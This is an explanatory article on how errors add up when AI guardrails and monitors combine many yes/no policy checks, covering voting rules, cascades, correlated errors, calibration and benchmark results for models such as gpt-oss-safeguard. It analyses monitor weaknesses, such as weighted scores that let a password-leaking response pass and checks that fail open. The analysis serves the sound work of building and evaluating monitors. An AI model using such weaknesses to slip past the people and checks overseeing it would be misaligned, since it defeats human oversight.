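# How errors add up when AI oversight combines many yes/no policy checks

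## How many yes/no answers become one decision

A large language model is a program that produces text, and many now also take actions, such as running commands or sending email. Companies that deploy one often use a second model to check its outputs and proposed actions against written rules. The second model's verdict determines whether an item is allowed, blocked or sent to a human reviewer. Developers call this kind of system a guardrail or a monitor.

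The rules vary a lot between deployments. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases for guardrails, mentions a short-video platform with a youth safety policy and a gaming forum that wants to catch posts about cheating. Even the simplest policies in the test set have 16 rules on average. A developer can show the model the whole policy and ask which rules a text breaks, or ask about each rule separately. Many small guard models can only judge one thing at a time, so the developer has to ask separately. For a policy with 16 rules, this produces 16 answers, which the system must turn into one decision. The quality of that decision depends on how good each answer is, how the developer combines the answers, and whether they are wrong on the same texts.

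A check is one yes/no judgment by a model on whether a text or action breaks one stated rule. The documentation page *ShieldGemma* describes how Google's ShieldGemma model makes such a check. The developer supplies a policy in plain words, and the software puts it into a template with the user's prompt. The template contains a question about whether the prompt violates the policy, and the model must begin its answer with Yes or No. The software then converts the model's internal scores for those two words into a probability of violation.

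A check can fail in two ways. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its miss rate is the share of real violations it does not flag. A single "accuracy" figure blends the two, which causes problems when several checks are combined.

### The combination rules

A combination rule turns several check results into one decision. The any-flag rule flags an item if at least one check fires, and the all-flag rule flags it only if every check fires. A k-of-n vote flags it if at least k of the n checks fire, and a majority vote is the case where k is just over half of n. A weighted sum multiplies each result by a weight and flags the item if the total is above a threshold. In a cascade, the checks run in sequence, and a later check, which usually takes more time or compute, sees only the items that an earlier one passed on.

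For yes/no answers, these rules are closely related. If every check has a weight of one and an item is flagged when its total reaches a threshold, a threshold of 1 gives the any-flag rule, a threshold of n gives the all-flag rule, and a threshold of k gives the k-of-n vote. A two-step cascade whose later check can only confirm or clear what the earlier one flagged makes the same decisions as an all-flag rule over both, but it saves money because the expensive check runs on only a small part of the traffic. If the later check instead runs on the items that the earlier one let through, the cascade makes the same decisions as an any-flag rule.

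Suppose n checks all judge the same rule, each with false alarm rate a and miss rate m. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one check doesn't change the chance of an error by another. We can then calculate the combined decision's false alarm and miss rates by multiplying probabilities. The percentages below are for three checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate.

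| Rule | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One check | a = 5% | m = 10% |
| Any-flag | 1 − (1 − a)^n = 14.3% | m^n = 0.1% |
| Majority, 2 of 3 | 3a²(1 − a) + a³ = 0.7% | 3m²(1 − m) + m³ = 2.8% |
| All-flag | a^n = 0.01% | 1 − (1 − m)^n = 27.1% |

For a k-of-n vote, the false alarm rate is the sum, over every j from k to n, of C(n, j) · a^j · (1 − a)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j checks out of n. The miss rate is the sum, over every j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, j) · (1 − m)^j · m^(n − j). If the checks have different error rates, products of the individual rates replace the powers.

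The any-flag and all-flag rules each lower the rate of one error but raise the rate of the other. The majority vote lowers both rates in this example, which explains much of its appeal. This works only because every check has low rates of both errors and the errors are independent.

Cascades that require confirmation at each step miss violations for the same reason as the all-flag rule, since a single stage's miss lets a violation through. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, warn that evaluation errors compound through pipelines with several judges. Even if three stages each independently recognise 85% of violations, a pipeline that requires all three to agree misses 1 − 0.85³, or 39%.

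### Two rules from working software

Oscar is a project by Google's Go programming language team to develop software agents that help maintain open-source code. Its source code lists eight safety policies, including dangerous content, harassment, hate speech, medical information and profanity (Go Authors, 2024). Oscar sends text to Google's Checks service, which returns a score and a result for each policy. A score at or above the threshold counts as a violation, and the default threshold is 0.5 for all eight policies.

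The Go Authors combine the answers in a short function. It sets a variable called "Violative" to false, runs the checks on each text part of the prompt, then runs them on the model's output. If any policy fires on any of these texts, the variable becomes true and stays true. This is called the any-flag rule. The Go Authors also wrote a test with one bad document and one good one, which passes only if the pair as a whole counts as a violation. The number of chances to fire therefore grows with the number of texts as well as the number of policies. With eight policies, a prompt of two text parts plus one output gives 3 × 8 = 24 checks.

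LiteLLM is a gateway through which companies route calls to models from many providers. Its *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a setup in which a judge model scores a request or a response from 0 to 100 on each criterion. The operator writes the criteria and gives them weights that add up to 100. The gateway blocks anything whose weighted average is below a threshold, by default 80. High scores are good here, the reverse of Oscar's. The documentation's example gives "helpfulness" a weight of 60 and "tone" a weight of 40. A response with 70 for helpfulness and 100 for tone gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100 = 82 and passes. With 60 for helpfulness, it gets 76 and the gateway blocks it.

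A weighted average makes sense for quality criteria, because a polite answer can make up for some lack of detail. But it can also let through a response that breaks a prohibition. Suppose an operator writes ten criteria with a weight of 10 each, one of them "does not reveal passwords". A response that completely fails this criterion and is perfect on the rest scores 90. It could completely fail a second criterion and still pass, because its score would be exactly 80, the default threshold. At that threshold, failing a single criterion with a weight of 20 or less can never block a response. The operator could raise the threshold to 95, but that would also block a response that scores 94 on every criterion and breaks no rule outright. LiteLLM's judge also returns a pass or fail for each criterion, but only the overall score triggers the block.

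Neither system blocks when a check breaks down. If the call to the Checks service fails, Oscar's code records the error and leaves "Violative" as it was. LiteLLM logs a warning and lets the response through if the judge call fails or the verdict is unreadable. A developer may prefer this because an outage of the judge would otherwise take down the whole product, but it adds to the miss rate. A check that misses 10% of violations when it runs, and fails to run 2% of the time, misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.8% of violations overall.

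### Different rules or the same rule

The formulas in the table assume that all the checks test the same rule. Oscar's eight policies are different rules, so they need a different calculation.

Suppose a policy has twenty rules and one check for each. A text that gives away somebody's home address breaks the privacy rule and probably no other. If the privacy check misses it, the other nineteen would flag it only by accident. Under the any-flag rule, the miss rate therefore stays about the same as the single check's, while all twenty checks add false alarms. A majority vote would not work here, because it would flag only texts that break eleven or more rules.

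When twenty checks test the same rule, a violation gets through the any-flag rule only if all twenty miss it, and a majority vote can cancel the false alarms of a few bad checks. The claim that "more checks make the system safer" does not hold for a list of different policies. People who apply it there are usually thinking of many checks of one rule.

Zhang and colleagues used both arrangements in their benchmark. To label the test cases, they had three models judge each rule and took the majority answer. To evaluate guard models, they asked about one rule at a time and collected the answers into a set of violated rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in this part of the evaluation, got the whole set right in 47.8% of the easiest cases. These cases have about sixteen rules each, so a model with 95.5% accuracy on single rules would score about the same if its errors were independent (0.955^16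 ≈ 0.48). Some of the measured errors may also be mistakes in the labels, since domain experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the labels "over 90%" of the time.

Real policies fall between the two arrangements. Oscar lists harassment and hate speech as separate policies, and a racist threat against a named person plausibly breaks both, so either check could catch it. Which arrangement is the closer match varies by violation, depending on how many checks have a good chance of firing on it.

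### False alarms and base rates

If each of the twenty checks for different rules has a false alarm rate of 1%, and the false alarms are independent, a harmless text passes all of them with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. The any-flag rule therefore flags about 18% of harmless texts.

Whether an 18% false-positive rate is tolerable depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are violations. Suppose one item in 1,000 is a violation and the system detects 90% of violations. Out of 100,000 items, 100 are violations, and the system catches 90. The other 99,900 are harmless, but the system flags about 18,190 of them. Only 90 of the roughly 18,280 flags, or about 0.5%, are correct, so a reviewer would go through about 200 flags to find one real violation.

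The same system looks far better on a test set with many violations. If half of the items are violations, 83% of its flags are correct, with the same checks. Violations are common in many safety benchmarks. In the easiest level of SafePyramid, for example, conversations break on average 5.5 of their 16 rules. Such a benchmark can measure how well a model applies rules, but the share of correct flags on it is a poor guide to live traffic, where nearly everything is harmless.

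If one item in 1,000 is a violation, the combined false alarm rate must fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct. Split evenly across twenty checks, that allows each about one false alarm per 22,000 harmless texts. To confirm this rate with 95% confidence, a developer would have to run about 66,000 harmless texts through each check without a single false alarm.

If the checks are independent, the combined false alarm rate is close to its maximum. The rate would be 20% if no two of the twenty checks ever raised a false alarm on the same text, and 1% if they all raised false alarms on the same texts. Real systems fall in between. Even at 1%, only 90 of 1,089 flags (8%) would be correct.

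### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for combining judgments by vote comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785 with juries and assemblies in mind. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are, and that each voter has the same probability p of being right, where p is greater than one half. Under these two conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and it approaches 1.

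If three independent checks are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%. With five such checks, the probability rises to 94.2%.

The effect of adding two voters to an odd-sized group shows why the threshold is one half. The newcomers change the outcome only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both newcomers vote against it. In these close cases, one voter breaks an even split among the rest, so the group is right with probability p, the same as a single voter. The newcomers therefore correct a wrong decision with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)². A correction is more likely exactly when p is above one half. Below one half, each added pair makes the group less accurate. For example, three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

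A check that misses most violations could still be deployed, because its overall accuracy can be high. Consider a check that misses 60% of violations and has a false alarm rate of 1%, at a base rate of one violation in 1,000 texts. Its overall accuracy is 98.9%, since almost all texts are harmless and it classifies 99% of those correctly. But it catches only 40% of violations, so a majority vote of three such checks misses 64.8% of them, more than one check alone. The any-flag rule, which flags a text if at least one check does, would cut the misses to 0.6³, or 21.6%, and raise false alarms to 3%.

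For this reason, a version of the theorem that treats guilt and innocence separately fits safety checks better. It requires each judge to be more likely right than wrong in both cases. For a check, this means the miss rate and the false alarm rate must both be below 50%.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best check when the checks differ in accuracy. If one check is 95% accurate, two are 70% accurate, and all three are independent, the majority is correct 88.9% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the 95% check alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. Adding weaker members lowers the group's average competence but gives it more chances to overrule a single mistake, so its decisions can become more or less accurate.

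### Errors that fall on the same items

Independence is the condition that most often fails. Two checks can run on separate servers, with no access to each other's answers, and still make the same mistakes. A sarcastic text, an unfamiliar dialect or a misleading quotation can cause both to err. The Stanford entry explains that among human voters, secret ballots stop people from influencing each other, but shared evidence and shared ways of thinking still make their votes tend to be right or wrong together.

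Checks by different language models are not fully independent, because the models have much in common. Li and colleagues found that 27 of the 49 healthcare studies in their review used only judges from OpenAI's GPT family. They point out that a judge from the same family as the model it evaluates has the same gaps in knowledge, and will give high marks to errors that neither model detects. Checks that use different prompts to one model, or several criteria in one judge call as in LiteLLM, seem even less independent.

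Errors are correlated if they fall on the same items more often than independent checks would produce. The usual measure for two yes/no variables is phi, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. If two checks have error rates e1 and e2, then

P(both err) = e1·e2 + phi·sqrt(e1(1 − e1)·e2(1 − e2)).

The first term is the rate at which both checks would miss a violation if their misses were independent, and the second is the increase from correlation. Suppose two checks of the same rule each miss 10% of violations, with a phi correlation of 0.4 between their misses. Then 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, so 4.6% of violations get past both checks, compared with 1% if the misses were independent.

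Among 1,000 violations, for example, both checks miss 46, only the first misses 54, only the second misses 54, and both catch 846. Each check still misses 100 in total. But when the first check misses a violation, the second also misses it 46% of the time, so it is a rather weak backup.

On harmless items, by contrast, overlap between the checks' errors lowers the any-flag rule's false alarm rate. Suppose each of the two checks has a 5% false alarm rate, again with a phi of 0.4. Both fire on 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.0475 = 2.15% of harmless items. The any-flag rule counts each of those items once, so its false alarm rate is 5% + 5% − 2.15% = 7.85%, compared with 9.75% if the checks were independent.

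| Two checks, one rule | Independent | Phi of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag, misses | 1% | 4.6% |
| Any-flag, false alarms | 9.75% | 7.85% |
| All-flag, misses | 19% | 15.4% |
| All-flag, false alarms | 0.25% | 2.15% |

Correlation between the checks raises the error rate that the developer combined them to reduce, and lowers the one that combining them makes worse. Under any-flag, misses go up and false alarms go down. Under all-flag, the effects are reversed. When any-flag combines checks for twenty different rules, the increase in misses mostly disappears, because each violation had only one real chance of detection, and the lower false alarm rate is a small benefit.

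A developer should compute phi separately on violations and on harmless items, because the checks' errors can overlap by different amounts in the two groups, and each overlap affects a different error rate. Phi also cannot reach 1 when the checks' error rates differ. If one check misses 1% of violations and another misses 10%, phi cannot exceed about 0.30, even if the second check misses everything the first one does. A phi of 0.3 can therefore mean moderate overlap between checks with similar error rates, or total overlap between checks with different ones.

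For larger panels, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes. With N voters who are each right with probability p, and an average correlation rho between any two of them, it is

p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1)·rho).

If rho is zero, the variance approaches zero as voters are added, and Condorcet's result follows. If rho stays above zero, the variance levels off at p(1 − p)·rho. With p at 0.8 and rho at 0.4, the variance is 0.16 for one voter and 0.075 for nine, and it never falls below 0.064 however many more are added.

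The effect on a majority vote depends on exactly how the checks' errors overlap, and pairwise correlations don't determine this for three or more checks. For example, suppose three checks always give the same answer on 40% of items and judge independently on the rest, with each check 80% accurate on both groups. The correlation between any two checks' errors is then 0.4. Their majority is right 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 89.6% = 85.8% of the time, so voting improves on a single check by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 9.6 if the checks were fully independent.

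When models differ in ability, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% on law questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The questions were multiple-choice, so the figures do not carry over directly to yes/no checks, where all models that err give the same wrong answer.

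### Thresholds, calibration and ranking

Most checks produce a score, then convert it to a yes or no by comparing it with a threshold. Suppose a check gives three violations the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless texts the scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses one violation and wrongly flags one harmless text. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm, but the check still misses the violation. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three violations but still flags the harmless text. No threshold classifies all seven texts correctly, because the harmless text at 0.6 scores higher than the violation at 0.4.

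A check is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 texts that a calibrated check scores at 0.8, about 80 are violations. If only 60 are, the check is overconfident at that score. Calibration matters when combining checks because the any-flag rule in Oscar applies the same default threshold of 0.5 to eight policies, and a score of 0.5 for profanity may not mean the same as 0.5 for dangerous content. Whether a model's probability of answering "yes" can be treated as the probability of a violation depends on how its developer trained it.

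Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes calibration gaps in one number. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a version that sorts predictions into bins by stated probability. Each bin's gap is the absolute difference between its average probability and the observed frequency, and ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the items. Suppose a check gives 900 texts a score of 0.1 and 100 texts a score of 0.8. If 5% of the low-scoring texts and 60% of the high-scoring texts are violations, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.2, and the ECE is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.065.

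When violations are rare, this average can be very low even if most of a check's confident flags are wrong. Suppose a check gives 990 texts a 0.01 probability of violation, and about 1% of them are violations. It gives another ten texts a probability of 0.9, and three of them are violations. The ECE is about 0.006, which looks excellent, yet seven of the ten confident flags are wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also describes the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and is 0.6 here. The same paper measures confidence in whichever answer the model picked, so a text with a 0.1 probability of violation counts as a "no" with 0.9 confidence. Readers need to check which probability each paper used before comparing ECE figures.

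AUROC measures only ranking and does not depend on thresholds or calibration. It is the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random harmless item, with ties counting half. The seven texts above make 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one violation and one harmless text. The violation scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 0.4 and the harmless text scores 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A value of 0.5 means that the scores rank no better than chance. Halving all seven scores would leave their order and the AUROC unchanged, but the highest score would be 0.45, so a check with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer catch any violations.

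## One text judged under many policies at once: OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label text according to a written policy. They have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. A conventional moderation classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples but is not given the policy that the labellers applied, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the new models take the policy as part of their input, reason about it in writing and then give a label. A developer can change a rule by editing the prompt. OpenAI has since published ready-made teen safety policies for the models.

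Both are fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. They follow the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts.

### The multi-policy test

OpenAI gave six models several policies at once and asked each model to label a text under every policy. A text counts as correct only if all of its labels match the reference labels, a measure usually called exact match. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports these results and the models' F1 scores on two public datasets. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of violations that the model catches).

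| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (untuned) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (untuned) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

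The models have similar F1 scores, but their multi-policy accuracy ranges from 32% to 52%. Fine-tuning raised the larger model's F1 by about 2.5 points on each dataset and its multi-policy accuracy by 13.8 points. The multi-policy gain may be larger partly because the internal test is closer to what OpenAI trained the models on. Exact match also magnifies small differences, because a text counts as correct only if the model gets every label right.

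### What 46.3% implies for each policy

If errors are independent across k policies, an exact-match rate of 46.3% implies a per-policy accuracy of 0.463^(1/k), by the same reasoning as for SafePyramid's sixteen rules. OpenAI does not state how many policies the test used, so any value of k is a guess.

| Number of policies | Per-policy accuracy if errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
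| 5 | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 94.6% |
| 20 | 96.2% | 97.3% |

The last column doesn't assume independence. The model got 53.7% of texts wrong, and each of those has at least one wrong label. If each has exactly one, average per-policy accuracy is at its highest, which is 1 − 0.537/k for k policies. If every label on those texts is wrong, it is at its lowest, 46.3%, whatever the number of policies. That would be very strange behaviour for a model, but it is quite plausible that some texts have more than one wrong label. With ten policies and an average of two wrong labels per failed text, per-policy accuracy would be 89.3%.

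The SafePyramid benchmark publishes its rule counts, so we can check whether errors on different rules are independent. On its easiest level, with about 16 rules in one prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got the whole set of violated rules right in 38.6% of cases. If errors were independent, that would imply 94.3% accuracy per rule. Zhang and colleagues also counted wrong labels, and found 18 for every 100 rules that either the model or the answer key listed as violated. Since the key lists an average of 5.5 violated rules per conversation, the model made 1.0 to 1.2 wrong labels per conversation, for a per-rule accuracy of 92.5% to 93.9%. This is slightly below 94.3%, so the errors cluster a little more than independent ones would. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 96.1% to 96.5%, and independence predicts 96.2%. Independence is therefore a decent approximation here, though OpenAI's own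 policies may overlap more than SafePyramid's rules do.

A poor model can have a per-policy accuracy above 90%. If every text broke exactly one of ten policies, a model that always answered "no violation" would average 90% accuracy per policy but would never judge any text correctly on all ten.

### A wrong label and a wrong decision

Suppose a post breaks both a harassment policy and a hate speech policy, and the model reports only the hate speech. Exact match counts this as a failure, but the any-flag rule still correctly blocks the post. Whenever all the labels are right, the any-flag decision is right too, so gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, with an exact-match score of 46.3%, would correctly block or allow at least that share of the texts in OpenAI's test.

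The gap between that floor and the accuracy of the any-flag decision would depend on the mix of harmless and violating texts. On a harmless text, any wrong label is a false alarm, and one false alarm is enough to block the text. Exact match and the any-flag decision therefore succeed on the same harmless texts, and any difference between the two figures must come from violating texts.

If ten checks are each wrong 7% of the time, independently, on violations and harmless texts alike, they get all ten labels right on 48% of texts. The any-flag rule wrongly blocks 52% of harmless texts, but lets through only 3.6% of texts that break one policy and 0.02% of those that break three. These miss rates are low partly by luck. When the relevant check misses a text's only violation, there is nearly an even chance that an unrelated check wrongly flags the text.

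The individual labels still matter if different policies call for different responses. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to sort outputs into a detailed taxonomy and choose a response based on the classification. A message about self-harm that gets only a violence label could trigger the wrong response, even though the system stepped in.

### One prompt or one call per policy

OpenAI's test put all the policies into one prompt. A guard prompt in *AdaGuard* (2026) shows the usual form of such a call. It gives the model a numbered list of policies, and the model returns one line per policy, labeled "Compliance" or "Violation". Making a separate call for each policy instead repeats the text every time and usually costs more.

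In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), Google researchers Thomas, Kelley and colleagues compared the two arrangements by testing two PaLM 2 models on comments that human raters had judged under four policies. They first gave each policy its own prompt, then put all four policies, with 40 clauses in total, into one prompt. For each policy, half of the test comments were violations. The table gives the larger model's accuracy and lists the policies in their order in the combined prompt.

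| Policy | Own prompt | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 90.1% | 87.5% |
| Harassment | 87.2% | 85.0% |
| Violent extremism | 88.1% | 79.0% |
| Election misinformation | 98.3% | 84.6% |

The smaller model lost about 3 points on each of the first three policies and 10.9 on the last, election misinformation. Thomas and colleagues think the last drop was the largest because that policy came at the end of the prompt. But they report only one order, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from the effect of the policy itself.

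False alarms may explain much of the loss. The models answered with a single "yes" or "no", which seems to have covered all four policies at once. When used alone, the larger model's harassment prompt wrongly flagged 19.3% of harmless comments, while its election prompt wrongly flagged only 1.8%. If the combined prompt also wrongly flagged 19.3% of harmless comments, accuracy on election misinformation would fall to about 90%, even if the model caught as many violations as before. That drop would account for more than half of the 13.7-point loss without any effect of position.

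The combined prompt was cheaper, at an estimated $762 for 50,000 comments compared with $1,137 for separate prompts. It was also good enough for some jobs, such as clearing comments that were probably harmless. Google tested this in a pilot on a live review queue, using one prompt for more than 20 policies. The prompt caught 95.1% of violations and removed 41.5% of the queue from human review.

Tests of newer models do not agree on which arrangement is better. Zhang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-safeguard and GPT-5.5 both ways on SafePyramid. These are their exact-match scores on two levels of the benchmark, one with independent rules and one that adds exceptions and conditions:

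| Model | Independent rules, one prompt | Independent rules, separate calls | With exceptions, one prompt | With exceptions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 46.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 37.5% | 2.3% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 47.8% | 35.3% | 51.5% |

The comparison behind the jump from 2.0% to 42.3% somewhat favours separate calls. For each separate call, the researchers organised the relevant parts of the policy in advance, so the model had less work to do in finding which exception applied to which rule. This help should matter less when the rules are independent. With independent rules, separate calls helped the larger guard model, made almost no difference to the smaller one and made GPT-5.5 worse.

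Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two models judge medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. Judging all criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The weaker judge, with 3 billion parameters, marked more criteria as met, especially those early or in the middle of the list. The effects were much milder on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI fine-tuned to make the smaller safeguard model.

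The main counter-evidence comes from Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*. They asked twelve models which of two responses was better on five criteria, in seven languages, and compared the verdicts with human preferences. Using a separate call for each criterion, instead of one call for all five, lowered the average score by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale when the models gave only verdicts, and by 3.0 points when they also wrote a rationale for each. The rationales from separate calls were twice as long but agreed less with the human labels. However, the study tested only five criteria, and choosing the better of two responses is a different task from finding violations.

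Errors in a shared call may arise partly because a language model writes its labels one after another, so each label becomes part of the input for the next. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge text and images, found that GPT-4o did clearly worse with all criteria in one call, even when told to treat each criterion separately. Its explanation is that the model tends to favour the same response on every criterion. In a safety check, this tendency would make errors under different policies more correlated. At a given per-policy accuracy, more correlated errors raise exact match, so a developer choosing between shared and separate calls should also compare the error rates for each policy.

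The order of the policies in the prompt matters too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a criterion's place in the prompt can bias its score even after correction for the order of the answer options. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) used models to rate business ventures and found that reordering the criteria significantly shifted GPT-5's scores on five of eight criteria. It proposes randomizing the order across repeated runs. A fixed order would bias the results for the same policies in the same way on every text.

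On this evidence, small guard models gain the most from separate calls, and a strong model with a list of independent rules may do better with one prompt. The results are too mixed to predict which approach will work better for a particular policy, so a developer would have to test both on labelled examples.

### Small classifiers ahead of Safety Reasoner

Either arrangement takes a lot of compute if a reasoning model has to read everything. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total compute for safety reasoning. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it therefore uses a cascade in which small, fast classifiers run first and Safety Reasoner reviews only the content they flag. The classifiers have high recall, which matters because content they miss never reaches Safety Reasoner. Their false alarms are tolerable because Safety Reasoner makes the final judgment.

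OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests considering such a classifier for more complex risks.

### Policy invariance

A model that reads its policy at run time can also make mistakes because of how the policy is worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) proposes a test for this. A reliable judge should change its verdicts when the policy's meaning changes, and keep them when only the wording changes.

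The researchers gave models records of AI agents' behaviour and a policy covering six kinds of unsafe conduct, and asked them to judge each record safe or unsafe. Then they reworded the policy without changing its meaning. For example, one clause reads "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." A rewrite puts the exception first, saying that sharing is acceptable once the agent has verified authorization and is otherwise a violation. Three annotators had to agree that each such rewrite preserved the meaning on six points, including scope, exceptions and risk tolerance. The researchers also tested a change in meaning by replacing a strict policy, which told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, with a lenient one that leaned toward "safe".

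Models sometimes change their verdicts on an identical prompt. Weng and colleagues measured how often this happens by running each prompt three times, then subtracted that rate from the share of verdicts that flipped after a rewording. The two middle columns below show the difference.

| Judge | Flips, identical prompt | Extra flips, all rewordings | Extra flips, exception moved | Flips, strict to lenient |
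|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

All five judges responded to the change in meaning, and all but one of the 516 flips went from unsafe to safe, as they should. Rewording had a smaller effect, but a real one for three of the judges. Gemini 3 Flash gave unreadable answers to 153 of the reworded prompts. Counting those as flips would raise its flip rate from 7.6% to 26.6%.

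A change of meaning flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, while moving an exception flipped at most 9.1% beyond the noise. These results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. Ordinary noise is enough to explain another result they stress, that 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's flips fell on clear-cut cases after a rewording, because this judge flipped no more often after a rewording than on an identical prompt.

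The smaller claim, that wording changes some verdicts, is well supported, and even a small effect adds up over many policies. If a developer rephrased sixteen policies and each label had an independent 3.5% chance of flipping, at least one label would change on 43% of texts. Ordinary traffic would probably show fewer changes, because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases. Different models tended to flip on different cases, so a vote among several models could cancel many of these errors.

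A judge that is steady under one policy may not be steady under another. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four small judges under the first policy, but the least steady when the researchers repeated the test with a second policy.

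## What a verdict's probability means after tuning

The tests of gpt-oss-safeguard counted each label only as right or wrong. Software can also read the probability a model assigns to "yes", as ShieldGemma's does. This gives a combination rule more information than a yes/no answer, but further training often makes the probability overconfident.

### Reading the score

Before it writes the verdict token, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. To get a probability of violation, the software takes the logits z for "yes" and "no", ignores all the others, and normalises over the two:

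p = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_yes − z_no))).

The probability p depends only on the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. If "yes" has a logit of 4.4 and "no" has 3.0, the difference is 1.4 and p is 0.80, so the check fires at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

After normalising, a model that gives "yes" 8% of its total probability and "no" 2% gets a score of 0.80, even though it would probably have written something else, such as a refusal. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by ending the prompt with an unfinished data field called "classification", so the model almost always continues with "Safe" or "Unsafe". If the model reasons in writing first, the unfinished field comes after the reasoning.

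### Why further training changes the score

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and its penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually follows. For example, if "yes" is the right continuation in 70% of cases, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61. If it gives 0.95, the average penalty rises to 0.93, because the penalty is much larger in the 30% of cases where "yes" is wrong.

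*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on this. If a pretrained model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, lowering its confidence in those cases would be an easy way to reduce the penalty, and training should already have found it. In the experiments, pretrained models that answered directly were reliably calibrated, but instruction-tuned models and pretrained models that reasoned before answering were not. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling many answers and counting how often the most common one came up, so the result is only indirect evidence about verdict tokens.

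Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check, typically with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the same example, a model that answers "yes" with probability q earns an average reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. The average reward is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though "yes" is wrong 30% of the time.

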